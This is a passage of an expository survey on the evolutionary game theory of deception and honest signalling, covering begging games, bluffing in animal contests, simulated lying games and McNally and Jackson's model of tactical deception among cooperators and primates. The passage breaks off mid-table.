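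If the penalty for begging is only 0.1, complete honesty can't last. Parents who can trust begging will feed every child that begs, so healthy children start to beg. If only a quarter of children are needy and all of them beg, three quarters of the begging is false and parents do better to refuse. Children then lose more by begging than they gain. Theorists call the balance between these extremes a hybrid equilibrium, in which some healthy children beg and parents sometimes feed a child that begs.

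At the balance point, neither side has a reason to change what it does. Parents are indifferent when half of the begging is honest, which happens when one healthy child in three begs. Healthy children are indifferent when q, the share of begging children that parents feed, satisfies q × 0.25 = 0.1, so q is 40%. Needy children still gain from begging, by 0.4 × 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.16 on average. But parents do no better by responding than by ignoring every plea, because begging by healthy children cancels out the benefit of responding to needy ones.

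Kane and Zollman ran simulations to measure how often populations reach each outcome, using a version of the replicator equation with separate populations of parents and children. They drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly honesty was possible, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of these games, hardly any starting point led to honest signalling. In a matching set of games with lower-cost signals, populations reached the hybrid equilibrium much more often. They also reached it more often than costly honesty in the vast majority of games in which children could choose between a low-cost signal and a high-cost one. The exceptions were games in which the high-cost signal cost little more than the minimum needed for honesty and the low-cost one cost almost nothing.

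Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* reports a similar result for the economist Michael Spence's model of education as a signal. Complete honesty seldom emerged there either, and partly informative mixtures were important.

In Kane and Zollman's equations, the share of liars may never settle at the hybrid equilibrium, because a population with only the equilibrium's four strategies keeps cycling around it. Kane and Zollman also supplied false begging as a strategy, so their simulations show only that partial lying is easy to reach once lying is available.

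Relatives can also be vague instead of dishonest. If need comes in many degrees, children with similar needs may all send the same signal. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that such signals can be honest without being costly, and that everyone does better with them than with costly signals. A child that exaggerated would have to claim a much greater need than its own, and the harm to its parent would outweigh the child's gain.

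### What a lie has to cost

The handicap principle was still the most popular explanation of honest signals when Penn and Számadó (2019) criticised it in *The Handicap Principle*. Its central claim, that an honest signal must harm the animal that sends it, is mistaken. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows this with a deliberately extreme example, in which animals can advertise any quality up to their true one without harm, but die if they advertise a higher one. They all signal honestly, and none is harmed. In the begging example, begging would be honest if healthy children lost more than 0.25 by begging and needy ones lost nothing. Honest begging is harmful in Maynard Smith's game because he made begging equally harmful to both kinds of children.

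Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point for a wide class of models. Write B(z) for the benefit a signaller gets if it asks for and receives an amount z, and T(z) for the effect of the signalling itself on its fitness. In the simplest case its fitness is B(z) + T(z). For the honest request z* to be stable, this sum must have its peak there, so

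B′(z*) + T′(z*) = 0 and B″(z*) + T″(z*) < 0.

These two conditions restrict how fast T changes around the honest request, but not T(z*), its value at that request. Suppose a chick would gain 0.2 for each extra worm. Asking for more than it needs must then cost about 0.2 per extra worm, but a fixed cost that is the same whatever it asks for makes no difference. Honest signals can even benefit the signaller apart from any response. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), an experiment with human participants, compared the two accounts and likewise favoured the one in which costs differ with the sender's condition.

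Listeners sometimes punish liars when no natural penalty falls only on them. Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock's tail with the black bib of the male sparrow, which shows how well the bird fights. A peahen can't check the quality of a male's genes when she chooses him, so the tail itself has to be harder for low-quality males to grow. Sparrows can test a rival's bib by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. Punishment by listeners may last longer as a deterrent than the difficulty of producing a signal, because signallers tend to evolve easier ways to produce it, while listeners gain nothing from making lying easier. But listeners make mistakes, and honest birds get hurt when others misread their bibs.

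Listeners also tend to punish only the lies that harm them, so their punishment discourages malicious deception but not harmless falsehoods. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. A buyer who was promised 30 may sue the dealer, but a buyer who was promised 10 will hardly complain, although both claims are equally false. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd found in *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (2000) that signals that take little effort to produce can be honest even between individuals with opposed interests, if the same individuals meet repeatedly.

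### Bluffing in contests

Rivals in a fight have fewer interests in common than parents and children do, so their signals are a harder test of honesty. In a game that Magnus Enquist published in 1985, two animals compete for a resource worth V. Each is weak or strong, and knows only its own strength. Each shows one of two signals, A or B, that take no effort to make, and then flees, attacks, or waits and attacks only if the other stays. When the animals signal honestly, strong ones show A, weak ones show B, and weak ones retreat from A. A weak animal that bluffs by showing A scares off honest weak rivals, but a strong rival attacks it at once, before it can escape.

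Whether bluffers take over depends on how often they meet those attacks. Suppose half of all animals are strong, and a share p of the weak ones bluff. Write C for the cost of being attacked by a strong animal, and W for the expected cost of a fight between two weak ones. A weak animal's choice between bluffing and honesty then has these consequences:

| Rival | Bluffing earns | Honesty earns |
|---|---|---|
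| Strong | −C | 0 |
| Weak and honest | V | V/2 − W |
| Weak and bluffing | V/2 | 0 |

On average, bluffing earns ½[V/2 + (1 − p)W − C] more than honesty. Suppose V = 10, W = 4 and C = 7. The advantage is then 1 − 2p, which is positive when fewer than half of the weak animals bluff and negative when more than half do, so the population settles with half of them bluffing. If C were above 9, no weak animal would bluff, and if it were below 5, they all would.

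Simulations of individual animals disagreed about whether such mixtures really evolve. Szalai and Számadó found several kinds in 2009. Hamblin and Hurd found no stable signalling at all, honest or otherwise, and in 2013 Helgesen and colleagues denied that mixtures containing cheats evolve. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, looked for the reason in four assumptions on which the 2009 and 2013 studies differed:

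| Assumption | Szalai and Számadó | Helgesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Available strategies | 8 | 324 |
| Starting population | the same 8 strategies | a random mixture of all of them |
| Payoff when two equal rivals both flee | half the resource, minus the cost of a fight | half the resource |
| Values tested for the resource and the costs | about 10,000 combinations | 12 combinations |

The number of strategies mattered least. Számadó made all 324 strategies available in all his new runs, and both honest signalling and bluffing still evolved readily. Only 36 of the 324 differ in practice, because an animal that is strong for life never uses its instructions for when it is weak.

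The payoffs mattered more. Those in the 2009 study favour mixtures because two bluffers that flee from each other also lose W, so as bluffers become more common, the advantage of bluffing falls twice as fast. In the example above, the lowest attack cost that prevents all the weak animals from bluffing drops from 5 to 1. But mixtures still evolved under the other payoffs in most of the regions Számadó took from the 2009 study.

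The starting population and the range of values mattered most. Populations that started with the eight strategies often evolved honest signalling or a stable mixture of honest signallers and bluffers. Those that started from a random mixture usually ended with meaningless signals, and the random start reduced honest signalling at least as much as bluffing. Within the range of values that Helgesen and colleagues used, signalling hardly ever evolved, whatever the payoffs or the starting population.

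This last result may depend partly on whether strength is inherited, which Számadó did not vary. In his program, animals inherit their strength, whereas Helgesen and colleagues assigned it afresh for each contest. In one of their sets of values, the resource is worth 100 and a fight between two strong animals costs each 15. A strong animal then earns 50 − 15 = 35 even against another strong one, while a weak animal that retreats earns nothing. If strength is inherited, weak animals should die out under these values, leaving none to bluff about being strong.

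Számadó defends the narrower starting population by arguing that real signals emerge from cues that already carry information, as happened with the robots' light, rather than from random behaviour. But the eight strategies already included lying, so Számadó's runs are good evidence that bluffing can last alongside honesty and weaker evidence that it appears on its own.

### Punishing liars in an unequal society

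Enquist's bluffers suffer because strong animals attack anyone who claims to be strong, but animals can also punish the lie itself. Paper wasps have facial markings that show how aggressive they are, and research suggests they punish wasps whose behaviour doesn't match their markings. Clark and Kimbrough's *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (2017) uses this as the starting point for a model with 3,000 agents in three castes. The higher castes are more aggressive and begin with more resources: 100 units for the top caste, 75 for the middle and 50 for the bottom.

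In each encounter, one agent sees another's signal and decides whether to fight or flee. An agent can bluff by claiming a higher caste, or lure weaker opponents by claiming a lower one. The higher caste wins a fight, and within a caste the richer agent wins. A winner from the bottom caste takes 25% of an honest loser's resources and 50% of a liar's. The middle caste takes 50% and 75%, and the top caste takes 75% and 100%. Clark and Kimbrough call the extra loss imposed on liars opportunistic punishment because the punisher profits from it. An agent that loses 90% of its initial resources dies. Its replacement copies the signalling strategy of the richer of two agents drawn at random from the same caste.

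Each run of the simulation began with 85% liars and lasted two million encounters, with 30 runs for each setting. With the penalties above, lying almost disappeared, fastest in the middle caste and slowest in the bottom one. With all the main settings halved, it still died out in the middle caste, but about a third of the top caste remained liars. With the settings cut to a tenth, the share of liars in the top caste did not change. Clark and Kimbrough conclude that under moderate or light punishment, honesty and deception can coexist in a mixed equilibrium.

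The evidence for an equilibrium is weaker than this suggests. At the lowest settings, the top caste averaged one death per run, compared with about 10,000 at full strength, so there was almost no selection. At the middle settings, lying in the top caste was still declining. Clark and Kimbrough also scaled the penalties together with the initial resources, the cost of fleeing and the amounts taken from honest losers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of punishment.

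Moreover, an encounter changes only the resources of the agent that decides whether to fight. As the model is described, an agent gains nothing directly when its false signal scares off or lures that opponent. Lying is then risky and brings little reward, and it persists where liars are seldom punished. This would explain why it persists in the top caste, whose members lose only to richer members of their own caste. The model supports the narrower conclusion that a penalty for lying removes liars slowly if they seldom lose.

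### A stable share of liars

Complete honesty often evolved in Számadó's contests when they started with the eight strategies, and heavy penalties came close to producing it in Clark and Kimbrough's castes. But Johnstone and Grafen, in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993), concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur. Universal lying leaves nobody to deceive. Where deception lasts, it is usually in part of the population, alongside honest signallers.

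The white-necked jacobin, a hummingbird, may be a real example. About 20 to 30 percent of the females look like males, according to Popular Science's *These female hummingbirds don flashy male feathers to avoid unwanted harassment*. A 2025 study, described by the University of Washington, combined a signalling game with data on the birds' behaviour. Females that resemble males suffer less aggression and get more nectar, but if all females looked like males, other birds would stop believing the plumage. Kevin Zollman, one of the researchers, describes the result as a balance in which some females "lie" and are sometimes "believed".

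The stable proportion of liars can also be close to zero. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (2024) simulated bacteria that cooperate once they detect enough of a chemical signal. Mutation could produce liars, which signal without cooperating, but they survived only where signalling and responding reduced fitness very little, and even there they were extremely rare. Cooperators gave off some of the signal as a by-product, with no extra loss of fitness, while liars lost fitness by producing it. In *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (2025), plants connected by fungi could falsely signal an attack, which made neighbouring competitors waste resources on defence. Selection could favour these false alarms, but it then favoured plants that ignored alarms, so the deception did not last.

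When liars and believers reach a balance, a heavier penalty for lying may not reduce the number of liars. In the begging example, the share of healthy children that beg at this balance depends on what parents gain and lose by responding, not on the penalty for begging. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 still leaves one healthy child in three begging, but parents feed 80% of the children that beg instead of 40%. The false begging stops only when the penalty is above 0.25.

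## Which kinds of lie selection favours

The false beggars and bluffers in these models all stood to gain at someone else's expense. Selection may act differently on white lies and spiteful ones. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) compares such lies in a single game whose payoffs alone determine whether a false message is selfish, generous or harmful to both sides.

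### Four kinds of lie

The sender rolls a die in private and reports a number, which may or may not be the true one. A receiver that believes the report guesses that number, and one that disbelieves it picks at random from the other five. A right guess earns both players 0. A wrong guess earns the sender s and the receiver r, either of which may be negative. Capraro and colleagues took the game from Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White Lies*, along with the names for the kinds of lie:

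| Kind of lie | Sender, if the receiver guesses wrong | Receiver, if it guesses wrong | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | gains | loses | yes, selfish |
| Spiteful | loses | loses | yes, spiteful |
| Altruistic white | loses | gains | no |
| Pareto white | gains | gains | no |

The payoffs depend only on how often the receiver guesses wrong:

| | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
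| Sender tells the truth | never wrong | always wrong |
| Sender lies | always wrong | wrong four times in five |

A receiver that rejects a lie still has to choose among five numbers, only one of which is right.

Suppose a share x of senders lie and a share y of receivers believe what they are told. A lie leads to a wrong guess with probability 0.8 + 0.2y and the truth with probability 1 − y, so lying misleads more often than telling the truth when y is above 1/6. Believing leads to a wrong guess with probability x and disbelieving with probability 1 − 0.2x, so believers guess right more often when x is below 5/6. Neither threshold depends on s or r.

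In the simulation, 500 to 1,000 agents play both roles. Each therefore has one of four strategies, which combine lying or telling the truth with believing or disbelieving. The population starts as a random mixture. At each step the program draws a model and a learner, and each plays the game with four random partners. The learner then copies the model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(π_learner − π_model)/0.1]),

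where π is an agent's payoff. If the model earned 0.1 more, the learner copies it 73% of the time, and if the model earned 0.1 less, 27% of the time. There is no mutation, so a strategy that dies out can't come back. Capraro and colleagues varied s and r between −1 and 1 and averaged up to 2,000 runs.

### Lies that nobody believes

With black lies, most senders ended up lying and most receivers disbelieving. When a wrong guess reduced the receiver's payoff by 0.5, the strategy of lying and disbelieving rose quickly to about 90% as the sender's gain, s, increased from zero, and it approached 100% at larger gains. Lying benefits the sender as long as more than a sixth of receivers believe. As lies become more common, so do disbelievers, which favours a return to truth-telling, but only weakly. The truth misleads every disbeliever and a lie misleads four in five, so telling a disbeliever the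 truth gains the sender 0.2s more on average than lying, whereas lying to a believer gains s more than telling the truth.

A lie that nobody believes achieves very little, and it isn't deception by the functional definition. A receiver guesses a die roll correctly one time in six with no message, and one time in five after rejecting a lie, because it has ruled out a wrong number. The sender still earns 0.8s on average, but only because a die roll is hard to guess.

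The high rate of lying is also partly due to the die having six sides. A sender that named a number at random would be wrong five times in six, which matches the share of lies at the game's mixed equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the receiver guesses right one time in six, as it would with no message, so the reports carry no information. In the coin-toss game of *When Less is More*, the corresponding share of liars is one half.

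Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2020) found in a follow-up study, *Lying on networks*, that every run ended with all agents using the same strategy, so they interpreted each percentage as the chance that a strategy takes over. The 2019 simulations used much the same procedure, so a figure of 90% probably means that nine runs in ten ended with everyone lying and disbelieving, not that a population settled at nine liars for every truth-teller.

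Receivers did believe black lies in one narrow range, where the sender gained almost nothing. When a wrong guess gave the sender 0.01 and took 1 from the receiver, the strategy of lying and believing took over almost completely. Senders then fool receivers with every message, which is malicious deception in the full sense. Because the agents play both roles, each keeps gaining 0.01 as a sender and losing 1 as a receiver.

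*When Less is More* suggests why. In its coin-toss game, the replicator equation predicts endless cycles: liars increase while more than half of receivers believe, and believers decrease while more than half of senders lie. In a finite population, chance soon eliminates one strategy in each role, and the side with less at stake usually wins. Its strategies spread more slowly, so the other side tends to become uniform first, and the slower side can then exploit it. In the die game, the receiver has 1 at stake and the sender has 0.01. Half the messages are true at the start, so disbelievers lose heavily and probably die out before lying has spread. Receivers then have no disbeliever left to copy, however many lies they hear. A few mutants might prevent this.

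### Generous and selfish lies can look the same

Altruistic white lies led to nearly the same behaviour as black lies. Most senders lied and most receivers disbelieved them, even though a believed lie here harms the sender and helps the receiver. Because a wrong guess benefits receivers, they gain by rejecting true reports. When receivers disbelieve, a sender bears the full loss if it tells the truth but only four fifths of it if it lies. Lying therefore limits the sender's own loss and leaves the receiver worse off than the truth would.

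Black lies and altruistic white lies resemble each other because the players' interests are opposed in both. With black lies, the sender gains from a wrong guess and the receiver from a right one, and with altruistic white lies the reverse is true. Both have the same mixed equilibrium, in which five sixths of senders lie and one sixth of receivers believe the message. An observer who saw only the messages and guesses would have trouble telling a population of selfish liars from a population of altruistic ones. Because malice is defined by payoffs, identifying it requires measuring who gains and who loses as well as counting false statements.

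Truthful statements are no better a guide. With Pareto white lies, both players gain if the receiver guesses wrong, which happens when the sender lies and the receiver believes, or when the sender tells the truth and the receiver disbelieves. Populations reached both outcomes. When a wrong guess earned the receiver 0.5 and the sender just above zero, senders almost always evolved to tell the truth and receivers to disbelieve it. As the sender's gain rose, populations became more likely to settle on lying and believing. Capraro and colleagues compare truth-telling among disbelievers to what Sutter called "sophisticated deception", telling the truth while expecting not to be believed.

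People also care about lying itself, but these agents cannot care about it. Erat and Gneezy found that a large fraction of participants were reluctant to tell even a lie that would have benefited both sides.

### Whether networks favour honesty

In a well-mixed population anyone can meet anyone, but real agents mostly meet the same few neighbours. For *Lying on networks*, Capraro and colleagues arranged 500 agents in a ring, linked each one to its four nearest neighbours, and then added each missing link with a small probability. A probability of 0.001 adds about 124 links to the ring's 1,000. This creates a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few shortcuts connect distant agents.

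Black lies were less likely to take over on networks than in well-mixed populations, but only where the sender's gain was smaller than the receiver's loss, and mainly on small-world networks. With a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 1, truth-telling strategies took over less than 5% of the time in well-mixed populations and between 10% and 20% of the time on networks. The outcome in which everyone lies and everyone believes also became more than twice as likely on networks, up from about 15%. Both increases were matched by a fall in the outcome in which everyone lies and nobody believes.

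Networks made altruistic white lies less common, but they made Pareto white lies more common when the sender's benefit slightly exceeded the receiver's.

The network limited which agents could play each other, but an agent could copy anyone in the population. Honest agents therefore had little chance to form clusters, which may have weakened the effect on black lies.

Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues (2021) restricted copying to neighbours in *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* and found a much larger effect. In their version, a sender addresses a whole group, and each receiver's payoff also depends on how many of the others guess wrong. They set the sender's gain at 0.2 and the receiver's loss at 0.3, and chose group payoffs that rewarded receivers for guessing right when others were wrong and penalised them for sharing the error. Honest believers almost vanished from a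 well-mixed population of 500 but reached almost 70% when the agents formed a ring of overlapping groups of four. Their share fell as the groups grew and was close to zero in groups of ten or more. On networks built from records of face-to-face contact, it ranged from about 17% in a primary school to over 60% at a conference.

Structure mattered much less in a model where agents lie about their past behaviour. In *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, Hartvigsen (2026) had 1,600 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid. In the runs where lying mattered, each agent repeated the last move its opponent reported, and opponents could misreport it. Mixed populations that started out at least 75% truthful became truthful cooperators, and those that started below about 70% became lying defectors. Whether agents played neighbours or random opponents had the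 least influence of the five factors Hartvigsen varied. But neighbours apparently replaced one another in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without any structure.

### Lies that hurt both sides

Spiteful lies disappeared in Capraro and colleagues' simulations at every setting and on every network, and all the agents ended up telling the truth and believing it. They could have ended up all lying and disbelieving, which is also an equilibrium. When nobody believes the reports, a true report always leads to a wrong guess, but a lie does so only four times in five, so lying harms both players less than telling the truth. Selection would therefore not favour lies for the harm they do, even in that equilibrium.

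The starting point may determine which equilibrium a population reaches. With these payoffs, lying earns more than honesty only when fewer than a sixth of receivers believe, and disbelieving earns more than believing only when more than five sixths of senders lie. The runs started with about half the agents lying and half believing, which leads directly to honesty. A population that started with almost everyone lying and disbelieving should stay that way, but Capraro and colleagues report no such runs.

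Kumar and colleagues found one well-mixed setting in which lies that would normally hurt both sides took over. In that setting, receivers earned a large bonus for guessing wrong together, so the lies no longer harmed them.

The size of the population also made spite very unlikely to evolve. Among N agents, selection favours harming others at random only if the victim loses more than N − 1 times as much as the actor, or 499 times as much in a population of 500. In the main set of payoffs that Capraro and colleagues simulated, the receiver never lost more than about 25 times as much as the sender.

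### When costly harm can spread

The N − 1 rule goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who in 1970 measured relatedness against the whole population, including the actor. By that measure, an actor's relatedness to a random victim is −1/(N − 1), which seemed to allow indiscriminate spite in small populations. Patel and colleagues class such harm as selfish. They leave the actor out of the baseline and compare its genetic similarity to the victims with its similarity to the bystanders who benefit.

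If Q₁ is the probability that the actor shares a gene with a victim, and Q₂ the probability that it shares one with a bystander, then relatedness to the victim is

R = (Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂).

If Q₁ is 0.25 and Q₂ is 0.5, R is −0.5, and spite can evolve if the victim loses more than twice as much as the actor. If the actor harms others at random, Q₁ equals Q₂, so R is zero and spite cannot evolve.

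An animal that holds more territory than it needs harms others in a way that looks spiteful but isn't. In a model that Patel and colleagues re-analysed, the territory size that evolves is 1/(aN), where a is the number of offspring lost for each extra unit of territory and N is the number of competitors. With ten times as many competitors, territories are therefore a tenth of the size. But an animal may compete only with those nearby, so indiscriminate harm can benefit it when its group is small, even if the whole population is large. Male fig wasps, for instance, fight harder for females when fewer males share a fig. A lie that sets back a nearby rival could benefit the liar in the same way, even if telling it used some energy.

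Changing how selection compares payoffs can favour spite more directly. Morgan and Steiglitz proposed a replicator equation, described in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024), in which strategies compete within each encounter:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ − gⱼᵢ) xⱼ,

where gᵢⱼ is what strategy i earns against strategy j. A strategy now spreads by earning more than its opponents, however little that is. Under this rule, a spiteful lie would spread among truthful believers whenever it cost the receiver more than the sender. The disappearance of spiteful lies in the die game therefore depends partly on its copying rule, which compares agents from across the whole population.

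Spite can also succeed when agents choose their own partners. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) simulated 50 agents, some of which gave up some of their own payoff to inflict a larger loss on whomever they met. All the agents gradually learned to visit the harmless ones, so spiteful agents seldom met each other, while harmless agents kept receiving spiteful visitors. Spite could spread from a single agent to the entire population when the harm was large enough relative to the sacrifice and agents copied those with the highest average payoff per encounter. When they copied those with the highest total payoff, spite died out, presumably because harmless agents took part in more encounters.

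Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, found another way for spite to spread in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Spiteful agents offered little but demanded a lot. Some agents were also prejudiced, meaning they treated other prejudiced agents better than the rest. With a low offer of 0.1 and a high offer of 0.5, the share of spiteful agents jumped once prejudice could shift an offer or a demand by 0.2.

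Neither of these models includes signals, so their spiteful agents cannot lie. Capraro and colleagues' agents could tell spiteful lies, but those lies died out. None of these simulations has produced spiteful deception, even though the modellers built in the spite or the lies. Clear cases of spite are also extremely rare in nature, according to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, partly because it is hard to rule out a later benefit to the actor.

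A gossiper can gain from a lie that hurts everyone else involved. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, analysed a gossiper that tells a receiver whether a third agent, the target, is cooperative. The gossiper has a stake in the receiver and another in the target, and a stake is negative if the gossiper gains when that agent loses. Suppose the truth would give the receiver 1 more and the target 4 more than a lie would, and the gossiper's stake is 0.2 in the receiver and −0.1 in the target. Telling the truth then changes the gossiper's payoff by 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.2 compared with lying, so the gossiper does better to lie. Wu and colleagues assume that receivers believe everything they hear, so their analysis shows when such a lie would benefit the gossiper but not whether it would keep working as receivers evolved.

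## How cooperation creates an opening for deceivers

Cooperators can often avoid being outcompeted by free-riders if they help only those that help others. But free-riders can then benefit from passing for cooperators. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, worked out when such pretence spreads and whether it lasts. Most earlier models of selective cooperation assumed that cheats do nothing to hide.

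### Passing for a cooperator

In McNally and Jackson's model, pairs of agents from a large, well-mixed population play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that cooperates gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. An agent that defects gives nothing and pays nothing. The modellers supplied three strategies:

- Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with other cooperators.
- Honest defectors always defect and do nothing to hide it.
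- Tactical deceivers also always defect, but pay d to conceal it, for example by cheating when nobody is watching or by lying about their past.

Conditional cooperators sometimes make mistakes, and cooperate with honest defectors in a share s of their encounters. A deceiver's concealment works with probability q. When it fails, cooperators still make their usual mistakes, so they cooperate with deceivers in a share

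q + (1 − q)s = q + s − qs

of encounters. Write x_CC, x_TD and x_HD for the population shares of conditional cooperators, tactical deceivers and honest defectors. Their average payoffs per round are then:

π_CC = (b − c)x_CC − c(q + s − qs)x_TD − cs·x_HD

π_TD = b(q + s − qs)x_CC − d

π_HD = bs·x_CC

A cooperator gains b − c from meeting another cooperator and loses c whenever it helps a deceiver or an honest defector by mistake. Deceivers and honest defectors receive help only from cooperators. A deceiver loses d in every round, even against partners that would never help it. When it fools a cooperator, the cooperator loses c and gets nothing in return, while the deceiver receives b, which makes this selfish malicious deception.

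In a population of conditional cooperators, everyone earns b − c. A rare deceiver earns b(q + s − qs) − d, so deceivers can invade if

b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c.

This is the same as c − d > b(1 − q)(1 − s). The left side is what a deceiver saves by not cooperating, minus what it spends on hiding. The right side is the help it loses when cooperators detect its deception.

McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, so cooperators earn 1 per round with each other. If concealment works 80% of the time (q = 0.8), cooperators help a deceiver 84% of the time. The deceiver receives 1.26 on average and can invade if hiding reduces its payoff by less than 0.26 (d < 0.26). If q is 0.5, cooperators help it 60% of the time and it receives only 0.9, so it can't invade even if d is 0. With these payoffs, concealment must work more than 58% of the time for deceivers to invade.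 An honest defector would earn only 0.3, so a population that resists open cheating can still be vulnerable to hidden cheating.

### Why deceivers lose to honest defectors

Suppose q stays at 0.8 and d is 0.15. The first deceiver earns 1.11, 0.11 more than the cooperators around it. Deceivers' lead grows as they spread, because cooperators waste more help on them, and reaches 0.27 when cooperators have almost disappeared.

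By then, however, deceivers have a different competitor. The difference between a deceiver's payoff and an honest defector's is

π_TD − π_HD = bq(1 − s)x_CC − d = 0.96x_CC − 0.15.

Hiding leaves a defector better off only while cooperators make up more than about 16% of the population. Once the cooperators are gone, a deceiver loses 0.15 per round while an honest defector earns 0, so honest defectors take over. Cooperators can't come back one at a time, because a lone cooperator would lose cs = 0.1 per round by mistakenly helping defectors.

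Deceivers therefore disappear, but they leave behind a population in which nobody cooperates. Without deceivers, cooperators would have outcompeted honest defectors from any starting share above one eighth. An observer who arrived after cooperation collapsed would find only honest defectors and might never suspect that deception had caused the collapse.

The deceivers' defeat depends on the assumptions that hiding carries a penalty and that defectors never help anyone. Neither holds in Hartvigsen's model of lying on a grid, where lying carries no penalty and one liar can trick another into cooperating by misreporting its last move. Populations of lying defectors scored an average of 20 per round, compared with 8 for truthful defectors and 24 for truthful cooperators. A single lying defector could take over a population of truthful defectors, the opposite of what happens in McNally and Jackson's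 model.

### When deception gets harder as it spreads

With q constant, McNally and Jackson found no stable mixture of strategies, because nothing makes deception less rewarding as it becomes more common. They suggested that cooperators might learn to recognise deception by encountering it, and chose the simplest formula with this effect, q = 1 − x_TD. Concealment then nearly always works when deceivers are rare, but its success rate falls towards zero as they become common. A rare deceiver among cooperators earns b − d, while the cooperators earn b − c, so it can invade whenever hiding reduces its payoff less than cooperating would.

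To find where the deceivers stop, suppose there are no honest defectors and write x for the share of cooperators. Then q equals x, and with the same b, c and s, cooperators help deceivers in a share 0.2 + 0.8x of encounters. The payoffs become

π_CC = x − 0.5(0.2 + 0.8x)(1 − x) = 0.4x² + 0.7x − 0.1

π_TD = 1.5x(0.2 + 0.8x) − d = 1.2x² + 0.3x − d.

They are equal when 0.8x² − 0.4x + 0.1 − d = 0, which gives

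x = 0.25 ± √(3.2d − 0.16) / 1.6.

With d = 0.15, the only positive solution is x = 0.604. Deceivers earn more than cooperators when the share of cooperators is above this value and less when it is below, so the population settles at about 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers. Honest defectors can't invade this mixture because they would earn only 0.18, while cooperators and deceivers each earn 0.47. But even the deceivers earn less than half of what they would if everyone cooperated.

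The balance depends heavily on the cost of deception:

| Cost of deception, d | Cooperators | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | no stable mixture | no stable mixture |
| 0.06 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.45 | 96% | 4% |

When d is below 0.05, deception barely lowers a deceiver's payoff. The expression under the square root is then negative, so deceivers and cooperators never earn equal payoffs. Deceivers earn more in every mixture and drive cooperators out. With no cooperators left to exploit, they then lose to honest defectors.

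McNally and Jackson also give a condition for a rare cooperator to invade a population of deceivers, printed as −cs < −d. The inequality appears to be reversed. When nearly everyone is a deceiver (q is close to zero), a cooperator loses cs by mistakenly helping deceivers, while each deceiver loses d, so the cooperator does better if d > cs. In the example, this means d > 0.1. When d is between 0.05 and 0.1, the mixture is stable once established, but a population with too few cooperators can't reach it. At d = 0.06, cooperators die out if they start below about 14%.

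Deceivers and cooperators coexist here because McNally and Jackson assumed that deception becomes easier to detect as it spreads. The assumption is plausible, but the model doesn't include a learning process that would produce this effect, and cooperators get better at detection with no loss of payoff. The result in the paper's title, that cooperation creates selection for deception, depends less on this assumption. Without cooperators to fool, a deceiver earns −d and can't compete with an honest defector, so cooperation has to come first.

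### Cooperation and deception in primates

If cooperation creates opportunities for deceivers, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often. McNally and Jackson tested this prediction on 24 primate species (three prosimians, seven New World monkeys, ten Old World monkeys and four apes). They scored each species from 0 to 3 by counting how many of these behaviours it shows: forming coalitions, sharing food, and caring for others' young.

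For data on deception, McNally and Jackson started with a catalogue that Byrne and Whiten had compiled by asking primate researchers for cases. A case qualified if an animal used a normal behaviour in a way that another was likely to misinterpret, to the first animal's advantage. McNally and Jackson added cases from later publications. Their regression controlled for the species' shared ancestry, the number of published papers on each species, and the relative size of the neocortex, the part of the brain that earlier work had linked to deception.

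More cooperative species had more recorded deception. Among free-ranging animals, the logarithm of (deception rate + 1) rose by β = 0.96 with each additional cooperative behaviour (standard error 0.34, p = 0.010). If the logarithm is natural, the rate plus one was about 2.6 times as high for each additional behaviour (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 5.3). With captive animals included, the estimate was 0.72 (p = 0.005). Relative neocortex size had no significant effect in either analysis.

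These data are weak, as McNally and Jackson acknowledge. The records of deception are almost all anecdotes, open to observers' conscious and unconscious biases, and the score records only whether each kind of cooperation is present or absent. The correlation also doesn't show that cooperation came first. Animals with complicated social lives may have more occasions both to cooperate and to deceive, and researchers who watch a species for its cooperation may notice more of its tricks. Counting published papers corrects for how much researchers study a species but not for what they look for. As a sharper test, McNally and Jackson suggest checking whether deception is more frequent where cooperation requires a greater sacrifice.

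### Cooperators, defectors and deceivers in a cycle

Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, put the three strategies on a square lattice, where each player meets only its four nearest neighbours and tends to copy a neighbour that earns more. They made deception infallible. A deceiver pays γ in every encounter, and conditional cooperators always cooperate with it. Cooperators recognise honest defectors with probability p and then refuse to help. Two players that cooperate with each other earn 1 each. A player that exploits a cooperator earns 1 + r, before any cost of deception, and the cooperator loses r. The average payoffs are:

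| | Meeting an honest defector | Meeting a cooperator | Meeting a deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest defector earns | 0 | (1 − p)(1 + r) | 0 |
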